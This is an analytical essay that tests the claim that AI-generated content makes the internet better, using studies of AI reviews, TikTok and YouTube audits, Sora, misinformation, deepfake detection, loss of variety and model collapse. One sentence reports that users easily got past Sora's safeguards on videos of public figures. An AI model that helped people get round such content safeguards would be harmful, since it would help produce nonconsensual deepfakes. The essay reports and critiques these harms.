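Reviews can become less informative if AI makes them more positive. Suppose half of all hotels are good, and people write positive reviews of good hotels 80% of the time and of bad hotels 30% of the time. After reading one positive review, a traveller should put the chance that the hotel is good at 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30), or about 73%. If AI raises those rates to 90% and 70%, the chance falls to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70), or about 56%.

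Some research suggests that AI reviews lose useful detail. Zhao and colleagues found AI-generated reviews more readable and coherent than human ones but less specific, emotional and empathetic. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), who cite this work in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, caution that such findings may not hold for other platforms or newer models.

Recommendation systems also use a person's past reviews to predict what they will like, and *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-written reviews make this harder. For example, if a chatbot rewrites a traveler's usual complaints about noise as vague remarks about comfort, the system may keep suggesting noisy hotels.

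But AI doesn't always make reviews more pleasant. Lerman and colleagues studied 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. They couldn't tell which reviews were AI-generated, so they compared reviews from the seven days before and the seven days after each time OpenAI cut its prices or released a cheaper or more efficient model.

Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it is linked to a confirmed purchase or experience. Fake AI-written reviews would be easier to post as unverified, so the researchers measured how unverified reviews changed relative to verified reviews of the same companies. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of events that affect both groups equally, such as a holiday sale.

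After OpenAI released new models or cut prices, verified reviews hardly changed, while unverified reviews became slightly more negative. The average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by about 0.46. New models drove the effect more than price cuts did, and it was strongest for companies with very many or very few reviews.

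Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies are using AI to attack their competitors. This is plausible, but the study doesn't identify who wrote the reviews. Trustpilot removes many fakes before anyone can study them, and it may be better at catching companies that praise themselves, which would leave mostly attacks visible. Companies would also have to respond to a new model within a week, which is slightly surprising. One of the listed releases was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers and can't write reviews, though including it would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one.

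The changes are small, and the researchers regard them as a lower limit because they capture only the immediate response to each event. More uniform wording might have been a clearer sign of AI, but the unverified reviews didn't become measurably more uniform. Still, the direction of the changes fits poorly with the claim that AI content is naturally kind. A model can write a convincing complaint about a restaurant owner's competitor as easily as a warm description of the owner's own restaurant.

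## What AI-made short videos contain

Most of the evidence so far concerns text, but No77e was describing videos on Instagram and TikTok. AI video is harder to study because no automatic detector works reliably on the short, often blurry clips posted there. Researchers therefore judge the videos by eye, which they can only do for small samples, so their results depend heavily on how they choose the videos.

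### AI videos in search results

In June 2025, the non-profit AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. The hashtags covered Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Pope, history and health, the last three in both English and the local language. The researchers studied search results because a feed depends on what its user has watched before (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). Two people separately coded the top 30 results of each search. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those cases by discussion.

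The researchers found AI images or footage in 344 of 1,410 TikTok results (about 24%) and 19 of 690 Instagram results (just under 3%). Their text gives Instagram's share as 4.9%, which doesn't match the counts in their table. Instagram's results included photos as well as videos, and the AI share may be higher in Reels, its short-video section.

On TikTok, the share ranged from 3% to 17% for health and from 18% to 40% for history, depending on the country and date. The researchers chose the hashtags partly because AI images of people such as Trump and the Pope had already caused controversy, so a quarter may be too high an estimate for hashtags in general.

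Many of the political clips were satire that showed Trump or Zelensky as a toddler or in absurd situations. History searches turned up first-person tours of the past, and health searches turned up AI pictures used like stock photos. More than 80% of the AI posts looked photorealistic, but photorealism is a poor measure of deception, because the researchers thought most of the political satire was too silly to pass as real. They described these types of content but did not count the posts in each.

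Some clips were misleading. A YouTube channel that specialises in AI explosions had posted one of them with a clear AI label, and somebody then reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran. This shows that harmless AI content can become false when someone else gives it a new caption. An Instagram video showed invented interviews with Iranians after the supposed fall of their government. Its caption began with the word "exclusive", and viewers had to expand it to find out that the video was satire.

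In the audit, TikTok users sent posts with AI imagery to other people about 15% more often than other posts. The AI posts were also newer on average, and they didn't rank clearly higher or lower in the search results. The audit didn't classify what the human posts showed.

Stanusch and colleagues found that of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose latest ten posts were all AI-generated, and only nine came from accounts that mostly posted ordinary material. They call the first group "agentic AI accounts", though an AI agent need not be running them. This weakens No77e's suggestion that the videos are pleasant because their makers have good intentions. Someone who posts AI clips every day probably wants views, and will make kind videos only as long as they attract viewers.

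### Accounts that post only AI videos

AI Forensics examined these specialists in a larger follow-up, published in December 2025. To find them, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) set up a TikTok account in Italy and opened a few dozen AI posts from accounts they already knew. They then scrolled through the new account's For You feed, the stream of videos that TikTok recommends, for two hours on each of three days. They watched AI videos to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds. In response, TikTok recommended more AI videos, and the team collected 383 accounts that posted them. They checked 354 of these accounts every day from 13 August to 13 September 2025.

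The researchers coded subject matter by account rather than by video, and one account could have several codes. Almost a third of the accounts sexualised women or girls, and some specialised in figures with childlike features. For example, 22 accounts posted scenes of young women in crowded underground trains, and some of these scenes came close to depicting sexual assault.

Eight accounts had joined an antisemitic trend that began as satire. In the videos, Orthodox Jews claimed that Cyprus or some other place had been promised to them thousands of years ago, and some of the videos then turned to derogatory stereotypes. One of these accounts got almost 1.5 million views with 23 posts before it disappeared. Other accounts posted fake interviews in which "immigrants" confirmed stereotypes about themselves, such as that they steal jobs or abuse welfare. An account that imitated ABC News and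 other broadcasters had more than 85 million views from 1,333 videos by mid-September and became inaccessible a month later.

These results don't show what share of TikTok's AI videos is sexual or racist, because the team deliberately looked for accounts devoted to AI content and TikTok's feed adapted to what they watched. The team acknowledges that its sample therefore included too many accounts with sexualised women. The sample is also tiny compared with the 1.3 billion videos labelled as AI-generated that TikTok says it hosts. The total number of AI videos is probably higher still, since more than half of the posts in the sample had no such label.

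Most of the videos in the audit lasted five to eight seconds, a standard length for video generators. The audit's cost estimates work out at between $0.80 and $2.50 per video. TikTok's main programme for paying creators requires videos of at least a minute, and only 13% of the audited videos qualified for payment. Some creators reached the minute by joining several versions of the same clip. One video showed children falling into a hole, disappearing under cement and being rescued by a cat, then repeated the story with slightly different pictures.

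Twelve accounts carried adverts, and two of these promoted health supplements. Fake health advice is one of the more dangerous uses of AI video, but both accounts' views fell steeply once they began advertising real products. The researchers couldn't tell whether viewers had lost interest or TikTok had limited the videos' reach.

### The most active and the most viewed accounts

The audit ranks accounts both by how many videos they uploaded during the month and by how many views they received. No account appears in both top tens, and their subjects are quite different:

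| Main content | Ten most active accounts | Ten most viewed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised women or girls | 5 | 0 |
| Toddlers or animals | 0 | 5 |
| Clickbait stories | 0 | 2 |
| Fake news reports | 1 | 0 |
| Satire of authority figures | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |

The five most active accounts with sexualised content uploaded 773 videos in the month. These received about 14 million views in total, estimated by multiplying each account's uploads by its average views. The ten most viewed accounts received about 346 million. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because the second appears to include views of older videos. For example, one food parody account received 19 million views in the month, although none of its new videos passed 10,000. But the gap is probably too large for older videos to explain fully.

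This shows why flow and exposure need to be measured separately. A sample of new uploads from these accounts would include a lot of sexualised women, while a sample of views would mostly include toddlers, animals and odd stories. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had picked up too many sexualised accounts, and still none of them reached the top ten by views.

That supports No77e's impression that the AI videos people watch are mostly cute or silly. But the audit doesn't give total views by subject, so sexualised accounts could together have a large audience even if each is only moderately popular. It also doesn't explain why sexualised accounts get fewer views. If TikTok limits their reach, the pleasant feed depends on moderation and could change if TikTok became more permissive.

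The most viewed videos were also more clearly kind than truthful. The second most viewed account posted clickbait stories and received nearly 76 million views in the month. Such stories are often about human misery or unexplained mysteries, with narration written by a model and a mix of AI and stock pictures. Another account in the top ten posted invented scenes from history. Such videos insult nobody, but they can lead viewers to believe in events that never happened.

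### What the 4.5 billion views cover

This audit's best-known figures, 43,000 videos and 4.5 billion views, are not totals for a single month, though people often assume they are. For example, Inside Telecom's *Gen-AI Content with Radical Anti-Immigration Themes Spread on TikTok* presents the 43,000 videos as the accounts' output in "just one month". The mistake is understandable, because the project page for the audit, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), mentions a month of analysis directly before these totals, and the full report's executive summary explicitly gives the monitoring dates as the period in which the accounts uploaded all 43,798 items.

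The results section of the same report has a different figure. It says the accounts had uploaded 43,798 posts altogether, of which 9,898 appeared during the month. The rest of the data confirms the smaller number. Only 205 accounts posted anything new, the most active one uploaded 374 videos, and the next uploaded 187. Even if every other active account had matched that second account, the total would have been:

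374 + 204 × 187 = 38,522

This is still below 43,798, so the accounts can't have uploaded all the videos in one month.

The 4.5 billion views are almost certainly a running total for all the videos then visible on the accounts. The top ten accounts had 346 million monthly views, so the other 344 would have needed an average of about 12 million each to reach 4.5 billion in a month. But the tenth most viewed account had only 14 million, and more than a third of the accounts posted nothing new.

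The correction matters for comparisons with human creators because the posts had built up over months or years. Active accounts posted 9,898 new videos in a month, an average of 48 each. A keen human creator could post that many, although the busiest AI accounts posted far more.

### The first 500 videos on a new YouTube account

The most often quoted figures for YouTube come from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing sells online video-editing tools, so it has a commercial interest in attracting attention to the subject. Kapwing created a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, in its feed. It counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 "brainrot" videos (33%). The first 16 videos belonged to neither group.

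These categories can overlap. Kapwing defines brainrot as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is "often generated with AI", but it doesn't state how many videos were both. Some coverage adds the two shares together. WeRSM's *1 in 5 YouTube Shorts Is Now AI Slop*, for example, concludes that more than half of what new users see is low-effort content, which would be true only if almost none of the brainrot was AI-generated. The combined share could be anywhere from 33%, if all 104 AI videos were also brainrot, to 54%, if none were.

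The count has other weaknesses. Kapwing doesn't explain how it recognised AI videos or whether a second person checked them. It sometimes calls the 104 videos AI-generated and sometimes AI slop, although its definition of slop requires them to be careless and low in quality. All 500 videos came from one account's feed. YouTube can adapt its recommendations to what a viewer watches, so someone who lingered on different videos might have seen a different mixture.

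Kapwing also searched the top 100 trending channels in each country for AI slop. The most viewed AI channel it found was India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in funny or touching human situations and had 2.07 billion views. A South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals had 2.02 billion views. Other popular channels offered Dragon Ball stories and quizzes in which Jesus has to outwit Satan or the Grinch.

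These subjects resemble the most viewed ones on TikTok and fit No77e's description well. They are weaker evidence about rarer material, because a channel can't stay among the most popular in its country if it offends too many people or breaks YouTube's rules. Some of the totals may include views from before a channel switched to AI. For example, Cuentos Facinantes, the AI channel with the most subscribers, dates from 2020, but its oldest remaining video is from January 2025.

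### Invented protests and sexualised children

Other investigators have looked specifically for harmful videos. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es identified 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated videos of supposed political protests (*TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere*, 2026). These accounts had published more than 5,800 such videos, which were connected to 18 countries and had over 89 million views.

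The captions described Venezuelans celebrating in tears, Iranians demanding freedom and a London march for Palestine. According to Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), the creators wanted to gain followers quickly so they could sell the accounts or earn money through TikTok's rewards programme. One person behind several accounts explained in detail how this worked.

Lies about politics therefore don't require a political motive. A creator can choose between videos of cats and videos of crying protesters according to which gets more views, and may well try both. The most viewed account in the AI Forensics audit, which posted animal and sports clips among other things, received about 98 million views in one month, more than all the protest videos had received when Maldita counted them. But watching a few invented protests may give a viewer a wrong idea of what is happening in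 Iran, and watching harmless videos as well won't correct it.

Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that Maldita had found more than 20 TikTok accounts with over 5,200 AI-generated videos of young girls in bikinis, school uniforms or tight clothing. The videos had gained millions of likes and shares. Comments under many of them linked to private groups on the messaging app Telegram that advertised child sexual abuse material. Some of the accounts answered direct messages with links to websites that sold AI-generated sexual images and videos of minors for €50 to €150, according to a CNN story carried by the local broadcaster KION. Maldita reported the websites and Telegram accounts to the Spanish police.

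These videos do harm mainly by sexualising children and leading buyers to illegal material. Sharper pictures would increase that harm, so the videos are a serious counterexample to No77e's view that the worst fault of AI slop is low quality. A detector of lies or insults would miss them, since they make no false claims and may not insult anyone.

We can't tell from either investigation how common such videos are, because Maldita searched for accounts that posted them. Even if they are rare, they are a serious harm that would not show up in a measure of average quality.

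### Sora and Vibes

No77e predicted that the internet would get better if a much larger share of its content were AI-generated. Two companies have offered feeds made entirely of AI-generated content, which are the closest thing to a direct test of this prediction.

OpenAI released its Sora app and the video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Users could upload a short video of themselves and let others put them into AI clips, which appeared in a feed similar to TikTok's. The app was popular at first, with over a million downloads in about ten days.

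People soon used Sora to make videos of the dead. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* describes deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, whose daughters publicly asked users to stop. OpenAI's rules didn't allow videos of public figures without their consent, but users found the safeguards easy to evade. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) says critics' concerns include nonconsensual images and realistic deepfakes "in a sea of less harmful 'AI slop'". No77e similarly describes a mostly harmless majority and a minority that does real damage, though nobody seems to have counted either group.

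Like cheerful text, these videos could be friendly in tone and still be unkind. Users may have meant a clip of Robin Williams as a tribute or a joke, but his daughter wanted them to stop.

OpenAI tightened the rules for its Sora app after complaints from families and an actors' union. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), the new rules reduced interest in the app. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February. The timing alone doesn't show that the rules caused this decline, because many new apps lose users once the novelty wears off. If the rules did contribute, companies have a commercial reason to keep their own rules loose.

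OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The reason seems to have been Sora's use of computing power more than its content. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to that use, and MacRumors cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the closure would free up resources for new models. The closure is therefore only weak evidence that people don't want AI-only feeds. More recently, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was planning to bring the app back.

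Meta launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated videos, inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. Users can generate a clip or remix one they have seen, then post it to Vibes or send it to Instagram and Facebook. Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* reports that the feed was still running in February 2026, when Meta was testing a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta cited "strong early traction", but Kumari's *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (2026) notes that the company shared no usage numbers.

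Remixing can also place a clip from Vibes among human-made videos on Instagram. Viewers there may not know that it came from an AI-only feed, and researchers would struggle to tell which platform's rules had shaped it.

### AI and human misinformation on X

None of the audits above applied its coding scheme to human-made videos, so they can't show whether AI videos are better or worse than human-made ones. People filmed sexualised women, staged shocking stories and faked news long before generative models existed, and AI Forensics says that such content has gone viral for decades. If a third of comparable human accounts also sexualised women, AI Forensics' most striking result would not be an argument against AI.

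*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI content with human content, but only in misleading posts on X. It covers 82,076 posts that users had corrected through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. Users write these notes about misleading posts, and X displays a note if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. A language model read the notes and identified 6,024 posts (7.3%) with AI-generated content, then rated every post on several scales.

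| Share of misleading posts | AI-generated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Positive tone | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low potential for harm | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| High potential for harm | About 5% | About 5% |

The AI posts were less negative, less believable and more often harmless than the human ones. This partly supports No77e, since even misleading AI content seems somewhat milder than misleading human content. But most of the AI posts were still negative, and about the same share of both groups had a high potential for harm. AI seems to have added more jokes and silly fakes without reducing the share of the worst posts.

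Drolsbach and colleagues also found that the AI posts spread further, with 40% more views on average. After adjusting for differences such as topic, tone and account size, they still found 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. A milder post does less damage per view, but the extra views offset at least some of that benefit.

AI posts are probably more believable than these results suggest. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if a note said so, so someone had to recognise it first. A crude picture of a politician riding a shark is easy to recognise, but a convincing fake could go unnoticed, or end up in the comparison group if its note said only that the event never happened. This selection could also make AI posts look less harmful than they are, if the most convincing fakes do the most damage.

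The ratings of harm and believability came from a model that had been told all the posts were misleading, not from people who had seen them in a feed. The researchers checked the model against three human coders, who usually gave the same answer as the model when comparing two posts, for example on which was more harmful. But the model was given only still images from the videos, so it could have missed a false claim in the soundtrack.

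Only a third of the AI posts contained video, and all of them date from before Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 made it easy to produce realistic clips with sound. Today's AI fakes may be much more believable. The study also can't show whether AI content is misleading more often than human content, because it included only posts that someone had corrected.

### How much of No77e's impression holds up

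No77e was roughly right about the amount. AI-made videos made up a quarter of TikTok search results and a fifth of the YouTube Shorts shown to one new user. Those shares are significant, but AI-made videos did not dominate either platform by late 2025. Their share of Instagram search results was much smaller.

No77e's description of popular AI videos is also fairly accurate. Animals, toddlers and fantasy scenes dominate both the most viewed TikTok accounts in the December audit and the biggest AI channels Kapwing found on YouTube. No77e had also noticed that many people argue in the comments about whether a clip is real. AI Forensics found that 16.5% of posts with comments had at least one that mentioned AI or questioned the video's authenticity. The share was higher for political videos and fake news.

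The claim that AI videos rarely contain lies or meanness is much weaker. It may be true of most of the AI videos people watch, but the audits found racist clips, invented news and sexualised children on accounts with millions of views. Both apps choose videos to suit each user, so No77e could easily have missed these, and neither No77e's feed nor the researchers' is a fair sample of what other people see.

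No77e's explanation also looks doubtful. Most of the AI videos in search results came from specialised accounts, and the people whose motives Maldita investigated wanted followers and money. Such people aren't necessarily malicious, and many make harmless videos because those are popular. But their good behaviour depends on what the audience and the ranking system reward, which is a less reliable protection than good intentions.

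No77e's boldest claim was that AI slop is better than the average post. Drolsbach and colleagues provide some indirect support for this, but only among misleading posts. Nobody has yet shown whether it holds for ordinary short videos.

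## Effects on trust, variety and human contribution

Even if AI posts are better than the average human post, they could make the internet worse by lowering the quality of human-made content or reducing readers' trust. The earlier calculation of average quality showed that even a small fall in the quality of human content can cancel the benefit of better AI content.

### How well people recognise AI video

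In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 20 reviewers real and generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The reviewers could call each clip real, generated or uncertain. They were right 71.9% of the time on real clips and 60.3% of the time on generated ones. They mistook real clips for generated ones 22.8% of the time.

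Reviewers recognised 75.8% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, as AI-generated, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one. For 633 generated clips, all five assigned reviewers thought the clip was real.

The task was harder than everyday viewing in one way, because the clips came without account names or comments that might have exposed the fakes. But the reviewers were well practised, with roughly 2,700 judgments each, and knew that some clips were fake. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants recognised real clips only 64% of the time, probably because knowing that AI clips may be present makes people doubt genuine footage. Someone scrolling through a feed may be less suspicious and fall for more fakes.

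When fakes are rare, viewers can doubt real footage more often than they believe fakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 crisis clips in a feed are AI-generated and that viewers do as well as Liang's reviewers. They would reject about 60 of the fakes but also about 205 of the 900 real clips, so more than three-quarters of the clips they rejected would be genuine. Adam Nemeroff's advice to assume that content is AI-generated could therefore lead readers to reject a lot of true information.

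*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at recognising AI-made images, audio and text, so the difficulty isn't limited to video. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) suggests that online communities can do better than individuals, presumably because one member may notice a clue that the others missed. But recognising a fake doesn't fully protect people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a fake confession still influenced participants who said they knew it was fake.

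### Overconfidence and sharing

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 US adults to judge whether 18 silent videos of everyday scenes were real or AI-generated. Half were made with AI tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants got 62.5% right, almost exactly what they had predicted on average, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by nearly 13 percentile points.

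Although the average prediction was accurate, individual errors were large. The weakest quarter of participants got 45% right but were 62% certain of their answers, while the strongest quarter got 82% right but were only 67% certain. A commenter's confidence that a clip is "obviously fake" is therefore a poor guide to whether it is fake.

Xue and colleagues also asked how likely participants were to send each video to friends or family. People who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share the videos. The difference was modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of excess certainty.

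Overconfident viewers were more willing than others to share clips they judged human-made and less willing to share clips they judged AI-made. A fake that convinces them could therefore spread especially well.

These results do not show that overconfidence causes sharing. Participants rated their certainty and their willingness to share at the same time, and being asked about a video's origin may have made it matter more to them than usual. They may also have wanted to share some AI clips as jokes, without misleading anyone.

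### The liar's dividend

Doubts about real footage can help people who want to deny what it shows. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. The tactic is older than today's AI tools. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, mostly in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician's remarks, then read a reply the researchers had written for him. Some replies claimed the story was false and stressed how hard it is to know what's true. Others blamed the politician's opponents for spreading it.

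Responding to written reports by stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In one experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support him fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In another, 44% of people who saw no reply believed he had made the remark, compared with about 36% of those who read a denial. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change in belief, so the lie may also work in other ways, such as by making the politician look willing to fight back. Fact-checking could remove the benefit.

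The same lies failed against video in three of four tests, where the politician gained nothing by calling a real video a deepfake. They worked in the fourth test, in which the politician blamed opponents. That test took place shortly after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was probably strong and more people had heard of deepfakes.

A newer experiment suggests video may no longer give such good protection. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video had been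 manipulated.

But apologising for such a video sounds like admitting to being drunk at work, so the difference in ratings could mean that apologising hurt the politician more than lying helped. Belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The experiment shows that falsely denying a video can work better than apologising for it, but not that it works better than saying nothing, because no group saw the politician stay silent.

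Neither team found that the false claims lowered people's trust in the media. A single false claim may be too weak to do that, or trust may already have been low, since no more than a third of the people in Schiff and colleagues' control groups trusted the media. Constant talk about fakes could have a larger effect. *Echoes of Doubt* points out that people already worry a good deal about misinformation and that generative AI may make them worry more.

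### An experiment at a German newspaper

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) studied how readers react when they learn how poorly they recognise AI images. The participants were 17,199 readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper where one of the researchers works, and 94% of them were subscribers. In February and March 2025, each took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. One group tried to say which pictures in three pairs were made by AI and got only 28% right, hardly better than guessing among the four possible answers. The other group saw similar but entirely real pictures, named the countries where they were taken, and got 88% right.

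The AI quiz increased readers' worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every news outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. The estimated fall in trust is 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in slides from July 2026.

Yet these readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, although this effect faded over the following weeks. Campante and colleagues found that, after five months, about 3% of the subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the others.

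People can trust a news source less and still use it more if other sources lose even more credibility. Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of the pictures in her newspaper are misleading, and 20% of those on social media. After the quiz, she raises these estimates to 7% and 40%. She trusts the newspaper less, but its advantage over social media has grown from 15 percentage points to 33, so her subscription is worth more to her.

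Critics of AI content can point out that a few fake pictures slightly lowered trust in a newspaper that had done nothing wrong, which is the kind of spillover they warn about. Optimists can reply that distrust didn't drive readers away from reliable news, and that fakes may even increase the rewards for careful journalism. That weakens the lemons argument, in which good producers leave because readers can't tell them apart from bad ones. But readers valued the newspaper more because AI pictures had made everything else look less reliable, which isn't quite the improvement No77e predicted.

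The result may not extend far beyond such readers. Nearly all the participants already paid for a newspaper they trusted, and visits increased among heavy readers but not light ones. People with no trusted source might simply believe less. The effect may also depend on surprise. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 readers in February 2026, the quiz no longer changed their concern or trust, perhaps because they had already learned how convincing AI pictures are. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), a trial by the same team with about 150,000 subscribers, taught readers to spot deepfake videos. It ended in October 2025, but its registry entry lists no results.

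### How better stories can make a narrower collection

AI can improve individual works and still make a collection less varied. Imagine 100 people each write a ghost story. Ten stories use each of ten endings, and readers score every story 6 out of 10. An AI tool then recommends one of the endings and helps people who use it write stories that score 7. Sixty-four people now use that ending, and four use each of the other nine.

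The average score rises from 6 to 6.64. To measure variety, we can calculate the effective number of endings, where each p is the share of stories with a particular ending:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ... + p₁₀²)

The effective number of endings was 10 before the tool arrived and is now 1 / (0.64² + 9 × 0.04²), or about 2.4. Someone who reads one story is probably better off, but someone who reads ten can expect to see the same ending six or seven times.

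In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model and had 600 people evaluate 293 stories. The evaluators rated the stories based on AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories resembled one another more than stories that people had written alone.

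Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. According to the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, writers who learn that AI makes their stories more successful have a reason to use it more, which could reduce variety further. This could happen even if nobody wants stories to be less varied.

Other researchers have found much the same in different tasks. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more similar ideas. It also cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that each human essay added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay. Dolezal and colleagues similarly found that AI pages on the open web are somewhat more alike than other pages.

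The narrowing also occurs with AI that isn't generative. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites Riedl and Bogert, who examined 52,000 chess players using AI analysis. The players improved but converged on similar openings. This convergence is partly a sign of learning, because some openings are better than others. Similarly, when a question has a factual answer, it is better for people to converge on the correct one than to give many different answers.

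AI isn't guaranteed to improve individual work outside the laboratory, either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that AI changed the petitions on one website but not how they fared.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which examines websites built with AI, notes that how much AI narrows variety also depends on when in the creative process people use it. A writer who invents her own plot and asks a model to tidy the dialogue will probably keep more of what makes the story hers than one who asks the model for a plot. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) observes that earlier studies cover only a few combinations of tools, tasks and users, so their results may not apply to other ways of working.

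These experiments also usually compare collections of equal size. If AI helps many people publish who would otherwise have written nothing, the larger collection could contain more kinds of story even though the average pair of stories is more alike. An experiment with a fixed group of writers can't detect that gain.

### Model collapse

Variety could also fall through model collapse, the loss of quality and rare content that can follow when each generation of AI models learns from the previous one's output. Developers train language models largely on material from the web, so text from today's models can become training data for later ones.

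Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about a local style of bagpipe music. A model learns the correct proportion and generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions this music is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about it and can't pass it on. If the subject survives the first round, it can still vanish later, and the chance that it is gone after ten generations is about 84%.

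Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this with real models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. Later generations became worse at predicting real text, and their output drifted away from the original material. In one example, a prompt about medieval architecture eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models degraded much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original human data in each round.

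That experiment suggests that collapse depends on discarding human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new AI data to it. In a simple statistical model, if E is the error after the first round of training, the error after n generations is:

replacing the data: n × E

adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) × E

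After ten generations, the error is 10E if the data are replaced and about 1.55E if they accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64E, however many generations follow, because each new batch of AI text makes up a smaller part of the total. A similar contrast appeared in experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules.

In 2026, the web is closer to the accumulating version, because AI text has spread but old human pages remain in archives and people still publish new ones. Developers can also filter their data or give more weight to text from before ChatGPT, and their models have kept improving. AI content on the web is therefore unlikely to cause total collapse.

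A less dramatic loss is still possible for subjects people have stopped writing about. An archive from 2021 contains nothing about a programming language released in 2026 or the bugs its users run into. Models can learn about these only if people write about them in public or AI developers obtain the information privately.

### Fewer questions, readers and clicks

Programmers used to discuss many such problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website. Posting there was already declining before ChatGPT. To separate ChatGPT's effect from that trend, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

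Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the sites used for comparison. Both beginners and experienced users posted less. The remaining posts received about the same votes as before, which suggests that the site lost good questions as well as poor ones.

The main cause is probably that programmers asked ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow. AI-generated answers on the site are unlikely to be the main cause, since Stack Overflow banned them within days of ChatGPT's release, although some certainly got through. A private answer from ChatGPT may be quicker and friendlier, but the next person with the same problem can't find it, and nobody can correct it in public.

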